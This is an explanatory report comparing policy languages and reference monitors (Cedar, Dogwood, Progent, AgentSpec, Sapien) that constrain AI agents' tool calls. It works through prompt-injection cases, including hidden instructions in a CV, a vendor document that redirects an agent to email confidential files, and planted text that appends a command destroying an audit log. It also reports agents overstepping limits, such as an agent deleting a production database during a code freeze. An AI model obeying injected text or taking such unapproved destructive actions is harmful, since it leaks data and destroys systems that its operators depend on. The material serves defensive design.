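# Policy languages for AI agents: one set of rules for prompt injection, data leakage and unsafe tool use

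## What agent policies are and what they guard against

An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools, such as functions for sending an email, reading a file or querying a database. *Agent Safety is a Box* (2026), an essay by Brooker, who works on agent policy as an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), defines an agent as something that "runs models and tools in a loop to achieve a goal". An agent policy is a set of rules that software outside the model applies to each action before it happens. A policy language is a notation for writing those rules precisely enough for a program to evaluate them.

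Brooker illustrates the appeal of agent policies with a shop that lets its customer-service agent issue refunds, but only one per order and never above the purchase price. If ordinary code outside the agent checks both conditions, the shop can calculate the most it could pay in refunds, and that limit holds no matter what an attacker sends to the agent's inbox.

Refund limits are an easy case for a policy language. It is less clear whether the same language can also handle hostile text, leaks of confidential data and destructive commands, which seem to have little in common.

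### The agent loop

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes a loop of four steps:

1. The application sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools, with the arguments that each one takes.
2. The model replies either with an answer or with a tool call, a structured request that contains a tool's name and its arguments.
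3. The application runs the tool.
4. The application sends the conversation back to the model with the tool's result at the end, and the loop returns to step 2.

Anthropic says of its tool use that "the model never runs anything on its own." Another program has to run the tool, and that program can refuse. A policy mostly acts after the model proposes a call and before the program runs it. Developers can't always check a call before it runs, though, because Anthropic's own servers run some tools, such as web search, and the application usually receives the call and its result together.

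Step 4 creates the security problem because the tool's result, which may be a web page, an email or a supplier's PDF, joins the developer's instructions and the user's request in one sequence of text. David C compares this with SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post on the blog of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. In an SQL injection, someone types database commands into a field meant for data, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data apart so that the database never treats data as a command. Language models have no equivalent, because they predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a system to score CVs. A candidate hides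 an instruction in a CV to approve it for interview, and the model may well comply.

David C thinks it's quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a privileged component that a less privileged party can steer into misusing its privileges. He therefore advises concentrating on deterministic limits on what the system can do, not just on keeping malicious text away from the model.

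For the same reason, a rule in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) does not amount to enforcement. When Microsoft announced its Agent Control Specification in June 2026, it pointed out that such a rule sits in the same stream as the attacker's text. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) tested such a rule in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. Their agent had to summarise a document that contained a hidden instruction to send top-secret merger plans to an outside address. With only a prompt against exfiltration, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. With a policy outside the model, it sent them in none, and it still completed a harmless version of the task every time. Five trials on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, are little evidence of how often a current model would follow the hidden instruction, but the policy's success did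 not depend on whether the model followed it.

### Three threats that differ in kind

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance for software developers, revised its list of the ten main risks in language-model applications in August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the top three as prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. The second and third correspond roughly to data leakage and unsafe tool use. The three are different kinds of risk, although ranking them in one list makes them look alike.

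Prompt injection is a cause of other harms. An attacker places text where the model will read it, and the agent follows the attacker's instructions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP uses a wider definition that can include a legitimate user's input. It also treats injection as a route to other harms, including disclosure of sensitive information. The headline suggests that prompt injection ranks first more because practitioners worry about it than because of the number of recorded attacks.

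Data leakage is an outcome in which sensitive data reaches a person or system with no right to it, and prompt injection is one possible cause. When OWASP (2025) introduced a separate list for agents, it described hidden prompts that had turned office assistants into "silent exfiltration engines". Data can also leak without a hidden prompt, through a tool call that looks normal. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) studies syntactically valid calls that move data along a path nobody authorised.

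Whether tool use is unsafe depends on the action, not on why the agent took it. Deleting a customer database without approval is unsafe whether the agent misread the request, obeyed an attacker or had access it should never have had. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, OWASP's list for agents attributes tool misuse to ambiguous prompts, excessive privileges or poisoned inputs. Only poisoned inputs suggest an attacker.

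A single event can therefore fall under all three headings or just one. An injected instruction that makes the agent email a secret is an injection, a leak and an unsafe action. The hidden line in the CV is an injection that leaks nothing and may involve no tool call. An agent that shows one customer's address in another customer's chat leaks data without calling a tool.

When an agent is about to send an email, a rule can't simply deny "prompt injection", because the injection happened earlier and isn't a feature of the email. The rule can either rely on evidence of an injection, for example that the agent has read text from an untrusted source or that a detector has flagged that text, or forbid the outcome regardless of its cause.

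### Three test cases

In each of the following cases the agent works for a company and has tools for reading files, sending email and running database commands.

Case 1, the injected email, is an example from Palumbo and colleagues. A user wants an agent to email a summary of a vendor's document. The document contains a hidden instruction to send internal data to an outside address. The agent reads the document and then a confidential file, and proposes an email that would send the file's contents outside the company.

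In case 2, the agent is about to email the same confidential file to an outsider by mistake, with no attacker or hostile document involved. For example, an employee might have told the agent to send the file to a colleague, and the agent picked an outside contact with a similar name.

Case 3 is an unapproved deletion. The agent is about to delete a table in the production database, the live one the business runs on. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a security vendor's guide, cites a real example from 2025, in which Replit's coding agent deleted a production database during a code freeze. Such a deletion can also start with an injection. In *AEGIS*, Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) describe an agent asked to summarise customer feedback. After reading planted text, it proposes a routine database query with a second command attached that would destroy the audit log.

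| Case | Prompt injection | Data leakage | Unsafe tool use | Facts that a policy can use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Injected email | Yes | Yes | Yes | Recipient is outside; contents are confidential; agent has read an untrusted document |
| 2. Mistaken email | No | Yes | Yes | Recipient is outside; contents are confidential |
| 3. Unapproved deletion | Not necessarily | No | Yes | Target is a production table; no approval exists |

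The emails in cases 1 and 2 could be identical. Palumbo and colleagues stress that a tool's name, such as `send_email`, is not enough to determine whether a call is safe, because the same tool is harmless when the message draws only on a public document. Microsoft gives the example of a credential for the messaging service Slack, which is fine for posting a meeting summary but becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document.

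So a policy needs facts from outside the call, and the cases it catches depend on which facts its author chooses. Palumbo and colleagues' rule for the injected email blocks a message to an outside recipient if it carries sensitive data and untrusted input has influenced it. The rule stops the injected email (case 1) but not the mistaken one (case 2), because untrusted input didn't influence the mistaken email. Without the condition about untrusted input, the rule would stop both emails, but it would also stop every legitimate message that takes confidential data to an outside lawyer or auditor.

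Their rule for missing approvals takes one line in Datalog, a logic language that began in database research:

`Deny(a) :- ProtectedAPICall(a), not HasApproval(a).`

The rule denies action *a* if it calls a protected interface and has no approval. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as `HasApproval`. Permission to delete one table should not cover another, and an agent might change the target after a human has agreed. The monitor in *The Claws in Plain Sight* therefore ties each confirmation to a cryptographic fingerprint of the complete call, so changing any argument voids the confirmation.

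### The reference monitor

A rule also needs a mechanism that applies it without exception. The standard account of that mechanism is in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), which presented the conclusions of a panel on security for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The panel worried most about a malicious user with a legitimate account and the ability to write programs. Anderson separated this threat from accidental spillage of classified information, which was also serious but which he thought familiar techniques could largely prevent. An AI agent can pose both problems, because strangers can manipulate it and it also makes mistakes of its own.

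Anderson's proposal was a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the user behind it may do. An implementation had to meet three requirements:

- It must be tamper-proof, because a check that an attacker can alter gives no security.
- The system must always invoke it. Any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security machinery and has to meet the same standards.
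- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, since otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson then checked the HIS 635, a commercial computer of the time, against this list. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check switched off, even when acting for a user. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor did not help, because it and its supporting software contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

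The requirements apply to agents almost unchanged. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) used them to assess current defences and found that rules in the prompt meet none of the three. A check outside the model can do better, but only for the paths it covers. For example, if a file tool refuses to overwrite a file but the agent also has a command line, the agent can overwrite the file from there.

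*Agenra* (2026), a language for authorising tool calls, illustrates a modern reference monitor. The agent can request an action but cannot change the policy or issue approvals, and the core that checks each call has formal proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. The threat model also lists remaining risks. The monitor cannot enforce a rule that the policy lacks, and if someone has corrupted the company's address directory, it can follow its lookup rule correctly and still approve the wrong recipient.

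### Verdicts, defaults and errors

The policy engine evaluates the policy on a proposed action and returns a verdict, and the action waits at the enforcement point until the verdict arrives. Yuan and colleagues contrast this with monitoring products that record tool calls, which can show afterwards what destroyed the audit log but cannot prevent the loss. Their system's three verdicts are allow, block and pending. A pending call suspends the agent while a human reviewer looks at the full arguments. Most companies would probably want a pending verdict for the unapproved deletion.

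In a realistic policy with many rules, two rules will eventually conflict or none will apply. Under deny by default, an action goes ahead only if a rule permits it. Under deny-overrides, one applicable prohibition blocks an action even if other rules permit it. Cedar, a policy language from AWS, follows both conventions. Its documentation says they make policies easier to read because only permissions grant access, so readers need not worry about cases the policy omits, and because permissions added later cannot override a prohibition. AWS has proved with automated reasoning that Cedar's decisions have both properties and do not depend on the order of the rules. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* applies the same conventions to agents' tool calls.

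Denying by default takes effort, because someone has to write a permission for every useful action. Palumbo and colleagues let whoever deploys their system choose the default. The choice matters when an agent gains a new tool. Suppose a policy forbids `drop_table` without approval, and someone later connects `truncate_table`, which empties a table but keeps its structure. If the default is to allow, the agent can now destroy production data, because no rule covers the new tool. Under a default of deny, the agent can't use the tool until someone writes a rule that permits it.

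The policy check itself can also break. An engine can crash, a detector can time out, or a rule can refer to a field that the request lacks. A system fails closed if it then blocks the action, and fails open if it lets the action through. Microsoft's specification calls for failing closed when there is an error in the policy, the evidence or the processing of the verdict.

When an individual rule causes an error, Cedar instead skips it, carries on with the others and reports the error. Its designers did not want an application with a hundred working rules to start refusing every request because one more rule had a bug. Skipping a faulty permission can at worst cause a refusal, but skipping a faulty prohibition on emailing confidential files could let the email go if a broad permission elsewhere in the policy allows it. The application can still block the action when Cedar reports an error,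 but its developers have to remember to build that in.

### Where the check sits, and what "unified" means

Developers can intercept an agent's actions at four main places. The software development kit (SDK) used to build the agent can pause a tool call inside the agent's own program, but it misses any call that bypasses the SDK. A gateway is a server between the agent and its tools. Brooker calls it "the singular hole in the box" because, in that design, the agent's network traffic can leave only through it. A browser can pause clicks, form submissions and page loads when the agent uses websites as a person would. A sandbox confines the programs that the agent starts, and a monitor there can check their requests to the operating system, as in *AgentBouncer* (2026), or all their input and output, as in *Kairos* (2026).

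With several threats, many kinds of evidence and four places to enforce, a "unified" policy could be any of three things:

- One notation for all threats. The same language can state the rules for the injected email, the mistaken email and the unapproved deletion, as Datalog does for Palumbo and colleagues.
- One decision procedure for all evidence. Labels on data, scores from detectors, the opinion of a judge model and records of human approval all feed a single verdict. Microsoft's specification gathers such evidence first and hands it to the policy engine in a standard form.
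- One policy file for many enforcement points. In Microsoft's example, a single file blocks external email both in a Python program and in one written for Node, a JavaScript platform.

A system can have any one of these without the others. Microsoft's file format is independent of the policy engine, so a company could use one format everywhere and still write its rules in two languages. Another company could write all its rules in Datalog but enforce them in only one of its agents. Even two programs that share a policy file can get different verdicts from it. In Microsoft's design, the host program must supply a snapshot containing whatever the policy needs to know about earlier events, and different programs may supply different snapshots.

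There are five main views on how a policy language for agents should work. The simplest approach is to judge each tool call by itself, from the caller, the tool and the arguments, which keeps policies short and easy to verify. Critics of that approach want rules that can refer to earlier actions, since the danger in a call often comes from what the agent did beforehand. A third group would label untrusted and sensitive data and write rules about where labelled data may go. A fourth prefers rules in plain language, with a second model judging each action against them, because formal notations cope badly with unforeseen situations. A fifth would stop looking for a single notation and instead standardise when the check happens, which facts the policy engine receives, and what the software does with the verdict.

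## Rules that judge one tool call at a time

A stateless policy evaluates each tool call using only the current request. The argument for such policies starts from the agent loop, where the model can only propose calls. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* concludes that developers should treat the model as an untrusted actor and put controls where its output becomes a tool call.

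These rules work without anyone having to detect an injection. A shop's refund limit holds whether an attacker's email or a misread order led to the request. This is an advantage because injections are hard to detect. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested three injection detectors on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle email, banking and travel bookings while exposed to text planted to redirect them. All three missed many attacks and raised many false alarms.

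AWS also considers two other ways to keep an agent safe. A hard-coded workflow removes most of the uncertainty, but also most of the reason for using a model. Asking a human to approve every step wears the human out. Simple rules on tool calls let the agent act freely within fixed limits, which people can check before the agent runs.

### How Cedar reaches a verdict

Cedar is the most developed language of this type. AWS designed it for ordinary applications, to decide which user may do what, and later applied it to agents. A Cedar request has four parts:

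- The principal is whoever makes the request, such as a logged-in user.
- The action is what the principal wants to do. For an agent, this is the tool.
- The resource is the thing the action affects, such as a file or a to-do list.
- The context is a record of other facts about the request. In AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, it includes the tool's arguments.

A policy starts with `permit` or `forbid`, says which principals, actions and resources it covers, and can add conditions after `when` or `unless`. A rule for the shop might read:

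```
permit(principal, action == Action::"ProcessRefund", resource)
when { principal.team == "support" && context.input.refundAmount < 500 }
unless { context.input.productType == "gift_card" };
```

A rule might let support staff have the agent refund less than $500, except on gift cards. In *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024), the engine applies such rules by selecting the policies that could concern the request's principal and resource and evaluating each one. It allows the request if at least one `permit` applies and no `forbid` does. Policies have no side effects and no general loops, so evaluation always finishes. In tests on three sample applications, Cedar was about 29 to 35 times faster than OpenFGA and 43 to 81 times faster than Rego, two other open-source policy languages.

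A policy can rely on some facts in a request more than others. The user's team would come from the login system, and the model can't change it. The refund amount and product type come from the model's tool call. Cedar can restrict those arguments to permitted values, but it can't check whether they are true. One of AWS's sample policies forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, which it takes from the tool call. A hijacked agent could supply a more recent date, so the limit holds only if the refund tool also checks the date against the shop's records.

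### What the analysis can prove

Cedar's designers left features out of the language so that a program could analyze policies without running them. A compiler translates the policies into a logical formula for an SMT solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or shows that there are none. To compare two sets of policies, the compiler produces a formula describing a request that one set allows and the other refuses. The solver then either finds such a request or shows that the two sets agree on every well-formed request.

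Cutler and colleagues give the example of a to-do list application in which interns may not create lists. If someone rewrites the rules to build this ban into the general permission, the analysis gives an example of an intern who could see a list of his own to-do lists under the old rules but can't under the new ones. Such analyses took 75 milliseconds on average to encode and solve. In 2024 the designers had proved on paper that the encoding gives neither false alarms nor false assurances, and were still working on a machine-checked proof.

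AWS describes a mistake that is easier to miss. A policy allows bulk discounts unless the product is a limited edition, and an administrator narrows the exception to orders of more than 200 limited-edition items. An order for 73 of them now gets the discount, because the extra condition makes the exception rarer, even though it looks stricter. The analysis labels the new policy "more permissive". It also finds permissions that can never apply, such as one for customers in both the gold and platinum tiers, and prohibitions that cancel a permission completely.

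A company can therefore prove, before deploying an agent, that no request for a refund of $500 or more will get through, whatever model the agent uses and whatever an attacker writes. The proof covers each refund separately, so the agent could still issue twenty refunds of $499. Brooker's shop also has a rule that each order gets only one refund, but Cedar does not count refunds, so the shop would have to record earlier ones elsewhere and pass the count to Cedar with each request.

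AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the agent product on 3 March; it applies Cedar policies at a gateway. AWS says it chose Cedar because auditors without technical training can read it, whereas natural language is too ambiguous for security rules and general-purpose languages such as Python are too hard to analyse. Analysis matters more as the number of tools grows and policies begin to interact. AgentCore analyses the whole policy set and refuses to attach a set that contains errors. It can also identify tools that the policies would always deny and leave them off the list given to the model. The design arguments are sensible, but AWS's post gives no figures for attacks stopped or tasks completed.

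### Progent: a new policy for each task

A general-purpose assistant needs email for only some tasks, but a single policy covering every task must always permit it. Progent, a research system from Berkeley and two other universities, has a language model write a separate policy for each task. Its rules allow or forbid a named tool based on conditions on the tool's arguments, which can include comparisons, lists of permitted values and text patterns. Like Cedar, Progent denies by default and lets prohibitions override permissions. When it blocks a call, it normally returns the reason to the agent so the agent can try something else.

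In Shi and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to do the weekly to-dos in Alice's email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The to-dos are to summarize recent messages and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the policy model proposes to allow reading email and posting to Slack. One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. The agent obeys it, but Progent blocks the call because no rule in the policy allows sending email.

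To propose these changes, the policy model has to read the same untrusted text as the agent, and an attacker could fool it too. Progent therefore checks each change with an SMT solver. If *A(P)* is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P′* takes effect automatically only when

*A(P′) ⊆ A(P)*,

which means that *P′* allows nothing that *P* did not. The solver looks for a tool and arguments that *P′* would allow and *P* would refuse. If it finds any, the change needs approval, either from a person or under a rule set in advance. Each check still concerns one call, but the policy changes with what the agent reads, so Progent is not strictly stateless.

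Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and on ASB, a second injection benchmark with ten agent scenarios. GPT-4o wrote the policies, and the researchers approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user.

| Benchmark | Agent's model | Attack success without Progent | Attack success with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
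| AgentDojo | Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| ASB | GPT-4o | 70.3% | 3.9% |

The first policy, which the model writes before it sees any untrusted text, cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 2.5% on its own. Human review of that policy and of every expansion brought attack success to zero, and only 6% of updates were expansions. Shi and colleagues describe utility as unchanged or marginally lower when there is no attack.

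The models are old, and the better ones resisted most of the attacks without help. Shi and colleagues also left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. They consider these unrealistic, because an attacker who controls the hotel information could falsify it. Progent also can't stop such attacks.

### AgentSpec: triggers, checks and responses

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, are more concerned with agents that do dangerous things by themselves or because a user asked. A rule in their language names an event that triggers it, one or more predicates to check, and a response:

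```
rule @confirm_large_transfer
trigger Transfer
check amount_over_limit
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger can be a planned action, a change in the agent's surroundings or the end of a task. Each predicate is a function that returns true or false, and the rule applies only if all of them return true. AgentSpec can then stop the agent, ask the user, carry out a specified action or have the model reconsider its plan, whereas Cedar can only allow or deny. However, AgentSpec lets an action go ahead unless a rule applies to it, and predicates written in Python can't be analyzed the way Cedar policies can. Predicates can also read the agent's earlier steps, although rules such as the one above need only the planned action.

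Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec in three settings, none of which involved prompt injection:

- **Code.** On RedCode-Exec, a set of risky programming requests in 25 categories, the agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them (79%). The share rises to 91% without two categories in which the agent's code turned out not to contain the flaw in question. On inspection, the researchers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless.
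- **Household robots.** On SafeAgentBench, an agent controlling a robot arm had carried out up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category, such as pouring water onto a laptop. With the rules it carried out none. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%.
- **Driving.** The rules kept an automated driving system within the law in all eight scenarios where it had previously broken it or become stuck.

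The researchers wrote these rules from the benchmarks' own descriptions of the risks, so the scores are better evidence that the language can express the rules than that the rules would catch new dangers. In a harder test, OpenAI's o1 wrote the rules after seeing a tenth of the risky cases, and its rules caught 87% of the remaining risky code. The checks themselves took a few milliseconds.

### The three test cases in Cedar

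The unapproved deletion (case 3) is the easiest to express, if the agent has a separate tool for deleting tables:

```
forbid(principal, action == Action::"DropTable", resource)
when { context.input.database == "production" }
unless { context has approval &&
         context.approval.table == context.input.table };
```

The approval record has to come from the company's approval system, not from the model. Without the words `context has approval`, a request with no approval would make the rule refer to a missing field, and Cedar would skip the prohibition in the very situation it was meant for. Cedar's validator can catch this mistake in advance by checking policies against a description of the application's data. It rejects a policy that uses an optional field without first testing that the field exists.

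Many agents instead have only a general tool that runs any database command as a string of text. A Cedar rule could search the string for `DROP TABLE`, but it would miss the command if there were two spaces between the words. It is better to give the agent narrower tools and to connect the general one through a database account that can't delete anything.

The two emails are harder. This rule stops both, assuming that `example.com` is the company's own domain:

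```
forbid(principal, action == Action::"SendEmail", resource)
unless { context.input.recipient like "*@example.com" };
```

It also stops every email to a customer, supplier or lawyer. The company could list approved outside addresses instead. That would probably stop the injected email (case 1), since the attacker's address is unlikely to be on the list. It might not stop the mistaken email (case 2), because the contact with a similar name may well be on the list too. The list also doesn't limit what approved contacts can receive. A rule could also refuse attachments that the company has classified as confidential, but an agent that has read the file can paste its contents into the message.

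Whether an email is harmful often depends on what the agent has read, which the request doesn't contain. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two identical requests. An agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a confidential inventory over the report file, and runs the same upload command again. The first upload should succeed and the second should fail. A stateless policy can't do that because it always gives the same request the same answer, a property AWS lists among Cedar's strengths. The host program could record what the agent has read and add it to the context for Cedar to test, but the difficult work of tracking would then happen outside Cedar. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), who enforce Cedar policies on a medical-records agent in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, also say that Cedar's stateless design limits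 tasks in which the order of actions matters.

### Attacks that break no rule

Even a perfect policy on tool calls can't stop an injection that changes only what the agent tells its user, such as the hidden line in the CV. When Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a stricter policy engine on AgentDojo in *Sapien*, 36% of the attacks that succeeded had the single goal of making the agent output a particular sentence.

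Some users therefore still need detection even when rules block an attack's effects. In June 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced that customers could add detectors for prompt injection and sensitive data to the same policy system. The detectors can examine text that an authorisation rule can't judge, but they bring back the uncertainty that the rules were meant to avoid.

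An attack can also use only permitted tools and arguments. In one of Tiffany and colleagues' attacks, the agent's task is to compile interview feedback into a file, and the attacker wants to turn a rejection into a strong recommendation to hire. The agent uses the right tool and writes to the right file, but the content it writes is wrong.

Defenders of stateless rules reply that narrow permissions for each task limit what an attacker can do. An agent summarising an inbox doesn't need to send money, so its policy can omit the payment tool, and a hijacked agent can then do little more than write a bad summary. Progent's results support this, but its attack success rates also count attempts that the model would have ignored anyway. Tiffany and colleagues measured the worst case by assuming that the attacker fully controls the agent and checking whether the policy still rules out the attacker's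 goal. They tested policies that list the permitted tools for each task but don't limit their arguments. On AgentDojo, these policies ruled out 83% to 87% of attacks, depending on which model wrote the lists. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks for which the researchers designed attacks on the tools each task needs, they ruled out 32%.

Narrow permissions can also block useful work. In one AgentDojo task, a user asked the agent to carry out a to-do list that had arrived by email. The policy model withheld the email tool as a data-theft risk, so the agent couldn't send a reply that the list required, and the task failed. Such failures were rare on AgentDojo, where agents with these permission lists completed at most two fewer of the 97 tasks than agents with no policy.

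Limits on arguments would stop more attacks than a list of tools, but the right limits aren't always known when a task begins. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to refund the person who sent them money last week. The policy has to permit a payment, but the recipient and amount aren't known until the agent has read the transaction history.

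## Rules that take earlier actions into account

A stateful policy can express the refund rule, which a fixed list of tools and arguments can't. It can require the agent to read the transaction history first, then permit a payment only to someone who appears there, and only for the amount that person sent. The policy engine compares the proposed payment with the recorded result of that read.

AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes failures that can happen without an attacker and in which every call would pass a stateless check. An agent looks up a customer, hallucinates a different account number and transfers money to it. A runaway agent makes dozens of trades that are each small enough on their own but together exceed the firm's risk limit. Another agent approves an insurance claim and denies the same claim seconds later.

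Many business rules also concern sequences. For example, a manager must approve a payment before it goes out, a trader must keep a running total under a limit, and someone who has read confidential papers may not write to outsiders afterward. A conventional application's code keeps the steps in order, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes, so software outside the agent has to check the order.

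### How Dogwood extends Cedar

AWS released Dogwood, an open-source policy language for agents, in August 2026. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, and Dogwood keeps Cedar's defaults. Dogwood adds a `when temporal` block, whose conditions can refer to earlier events in the same session (a series of calls that the application groups under one identifier).

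AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* defines three kinds of event. A request event records the arguments of an authorised call. A response event records the arguments and results of a call that the tool completed successfully. An error event records that a policy refused the call or that the tool failed. Each condition specifies the kind of event to match. For example, a rule can forbid transfers for three minutes after a refused balance lookup by matching an error event.

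Four operators cover most rules:

- `formerly within 1h E` is true if event *E* occurred in the past hour.
- `C since within 1h E` is true if *E* occurred in the past hour and condition *C* has held ever since.
- `count` gives the number of matching events in a window.
- `sum` adds up a number that those events carry, such as the amount of each transfer.

One of AWS's examples permits a share sale only if someone approved it within the past hour. Without AWS's longer names and a required field that identifies the gateway, it reads:

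```
permit(principal, action == Action::"SellShares", resource)
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h Action::"ApproveSale"::response{
    output.approved: true,
    input.shares: context.input.shares,
    input.stock: context.input.stock
  }
};
```

Suppose the agent asks at 10:00 for approval to sell 100 shares in a company, and a manager agrees. The approval tool returns `approved: true`, and the engine stores the response with the stock and the number of shares. At 10:40 the agent proposes the sale. The engine searches the past hour for an approval of the same stock and number of shares, finds one, and permits the sale. It would refuse a sale of 150 shares, or a sale of 100 at 11:05. If the manager had said no, the approval tool would still have run successfully and produced a response event, but `approved` would have been false and the engine would have refused the sale.

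InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* explains that Dogwood turns each temporal condition into a field in the request's context. Dogwood's interpreter fills in the field from the history. Cedar never reads the history itself and evaluates the field like any ordinary condition, such as `context.approvedInPastHour`. In the Cedar rule for deleting a table, the host program had to find the approval and supply it, but Dogwood does this automatically.

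The share-sale rule still has a gap. At 10:41 the agent could sell another 100 shares on the same approval, which is less than an hour old. The `since` operator can make an approval good for one sale:

```
!Action::"SellShares"::response{}
since within 1h
Action::"ApproveSale"::response{ ... }
```

This holds only if no sale has finished since the approval, so the first completed sale uses up the approval. Requiring two approvers is harder. AWS warns that `count` counts events, not people, so two approvals from one manager would satisfy a rule meant to require two managers.

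### Three transfers at once

Agents often make several tool calls in parallel, and a rule that works for calls in sequence can then fail. In an AWS example reported by InfoQ, an agent may transfer at most $5,000 and proposes three transfers of $2,000. All three requests arrive before any transfer has finished.

| Transfer | Total of completed responses | Total of requests, including this one | Rule that sums responses | Rule that sums requests |
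|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $0 | $2,000 | Allow | Allow |
| Second | $0 | $4,000 | Allow | Allow |
| Third | $0 | $6,000 | Allow | Deny |

Under the rule that sums responses, $6,000 leaves the account. The safer rule is a `forbid` with a condition like this:

```
exists (spent: Long).
  (sum a for (a: Long), (t: Timepoint). where
    (formerly within 24h
      (Action::"Transfer"::request{ input.amount: a } && tp(t))))
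  == spent && spent > 5000
```

The variable `a` is the amount of each transfer request in the past day, and `spent` is the sum of those amounts. The variable `t` distinguishes requests by their place in the history, so two transfers of $2,000 both count toward the total.

Summing requests also has a drawback, because a transfer that the engine permits but the bank rejects still counts toward the limit. Some rules also have to check responses. AWS gives the example of a cool-down that forbids a transfer within a minute of the last one. If the rule checked requests, each new request would match itself and the agent could never transfer anything. The single-use approval checks responses for the same reason, so it has the same problem with parallel calls. Two sales proposed together could both go through on one approval, because neither has finished when the engine checks the other.

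### What the history costs

InfoQ lists three drawbacks that AWS acknowledges. The engine has to store events, checks can take longer as the log grows, and Cedar's automated analysis doesn't work on temporal conditions. AWS gives this last limitation as its reason for building a separate language instead of extending Cedar.

Losing the analysis matters because sequence rules are easy to get wrong. In AWS's worked example of a private-banking agent, five separate `permit` rules each set a different requirement for trades, such as a recent price or the right client's portfolio. But one applicable permission is enough to allow a request. If a bank deployed these rules as written, the approval rule, which exempts trades under $25,000, would by itself allow a small trade with a stale price and the wrong portfolio. Requirements that must all hold belong in a single permission or in prohibitions.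 Another rule is meant to withdraw trading rights after 15 minutes without contact from the advisor, but as written it permits trades only after 15 minutes without contact. Cedar's analysis might have exposed both mistakes by producing examples of requests that the rules wrongly allow.

Some developers still give priority to policies that a program can analyze. NVIDIA's OpenShell, a sandbox for agents, is adopting Cedar partly because a program can always compare two Cedar policies. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) presents temporal policies, which take earlier actions into account, as a later step.

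The history also has to be trustworthy. InfoQ notes that Dogwood's operators need reliable timestamps, authenticated events and durable storage, and must keep each customer's history separate. The log may hold sensitive data, so operators also need a rule for when to delete old entries. AWS intended the interpreter it published in August for experiments, not production. It has since introduced a Dogwood Local Engine and Strands Box, a sandbox for agents that uses Dogwood.

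### Sapien: a pattern for the whole task

A Dogwood rule usually applies to every task an agent does. Sapien, a research system from Google, instead has a language model write a policy for each task. Progent does this too, but Sapien's policy describes the whole sequence of permitted calls. The model writes the policy using only the user's request and the tools' documentation, before the agent reads anything an attacker might have planted.

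The notation builds on regular expressions, which programmers normally use to describe patterns in text. In Sapien the units are tool calls instead of characters. `a . b` means *a* and then *b*, `a + b` means one or the other, `a*` means any number of repetitions, and `a || b` means that the steps of two subtasks may interleave. A policy for the refund could read:

```
list_transactions@history .
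send_money(recipient=PREDICATE(sent_money_last_week),
           amount=PREDICATE(matches_payment))
```

Here `@history` binds the first call and its result to a variable. The two predicates are short Python functions, also written by the model, that look for the proposed recipient and amount in that result. The pattern ends after one payment, so Sapien would refuse a second.

Sometimes the user's request doesn't specify the task, as when a user asks the agent to do the jobs listed on a web page. Sapien at first permits only the call that fetches the page and leaves a hole, written `defer`, in the pattern. When the page arrives, the model writes a policy for the jobs on it, and Sapien inserts that policy into the hole. An attacker who can edit the page can therefore get malicious jobs permitted. Tiffany and colleagues accept this risk because the user has let the page supply the instructions,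 and an attacker who can edit those instructions doesn't need to trick the model.

A predicate can also use a language model to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a particular file. The answer can only narrow what the rest of the pattern allows. If hidden text in the file causes a wrong answer, the email may have the wrong contents, but if the policy fixes the address, the email still can't go to a different one.

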